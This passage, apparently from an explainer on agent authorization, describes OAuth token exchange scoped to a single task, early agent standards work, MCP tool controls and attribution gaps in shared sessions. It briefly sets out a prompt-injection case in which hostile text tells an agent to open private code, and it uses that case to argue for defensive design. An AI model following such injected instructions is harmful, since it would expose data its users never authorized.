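OAuth already supports such exchanges through *token exchange*. In the example channel, the analyst's request could produce a token for comparing last month's invoices. The agent's software would exchange it for one credential that can read the mailbox and another that can query the warehouse. If the agent then read hostile text with instructions to open private code, it would have no credential to do so, even though the channel normally allows that access. But the agent would also have to request a new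 grant whenever a legitimate task needed access that the original token didn't cover.

Standards for doing this with agents were still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. A proposal called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* had been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In August, OpenAI described the proposal as one group's draft, not an adopted standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also started an initiative on agent standards.

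MCP already offers some of the necessary controls. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users can allow or restrict particular tools for each task and grant one-time access to sensitive information. But the Forum warns that the protocol alone doesn't guarantee security, which depends on how carefully developers implement these controls.

A token for one person's task doesn't cover the other people in a shared session. The analyst asks for the comparison, the engineer tells the agent to leave out the test servers, and the contractor reads the result. If the token names only the analyst, the warehouse's log will attribute the engineer's change to the analyst, and the token won't show whether the contractor was allowed to see the answer.
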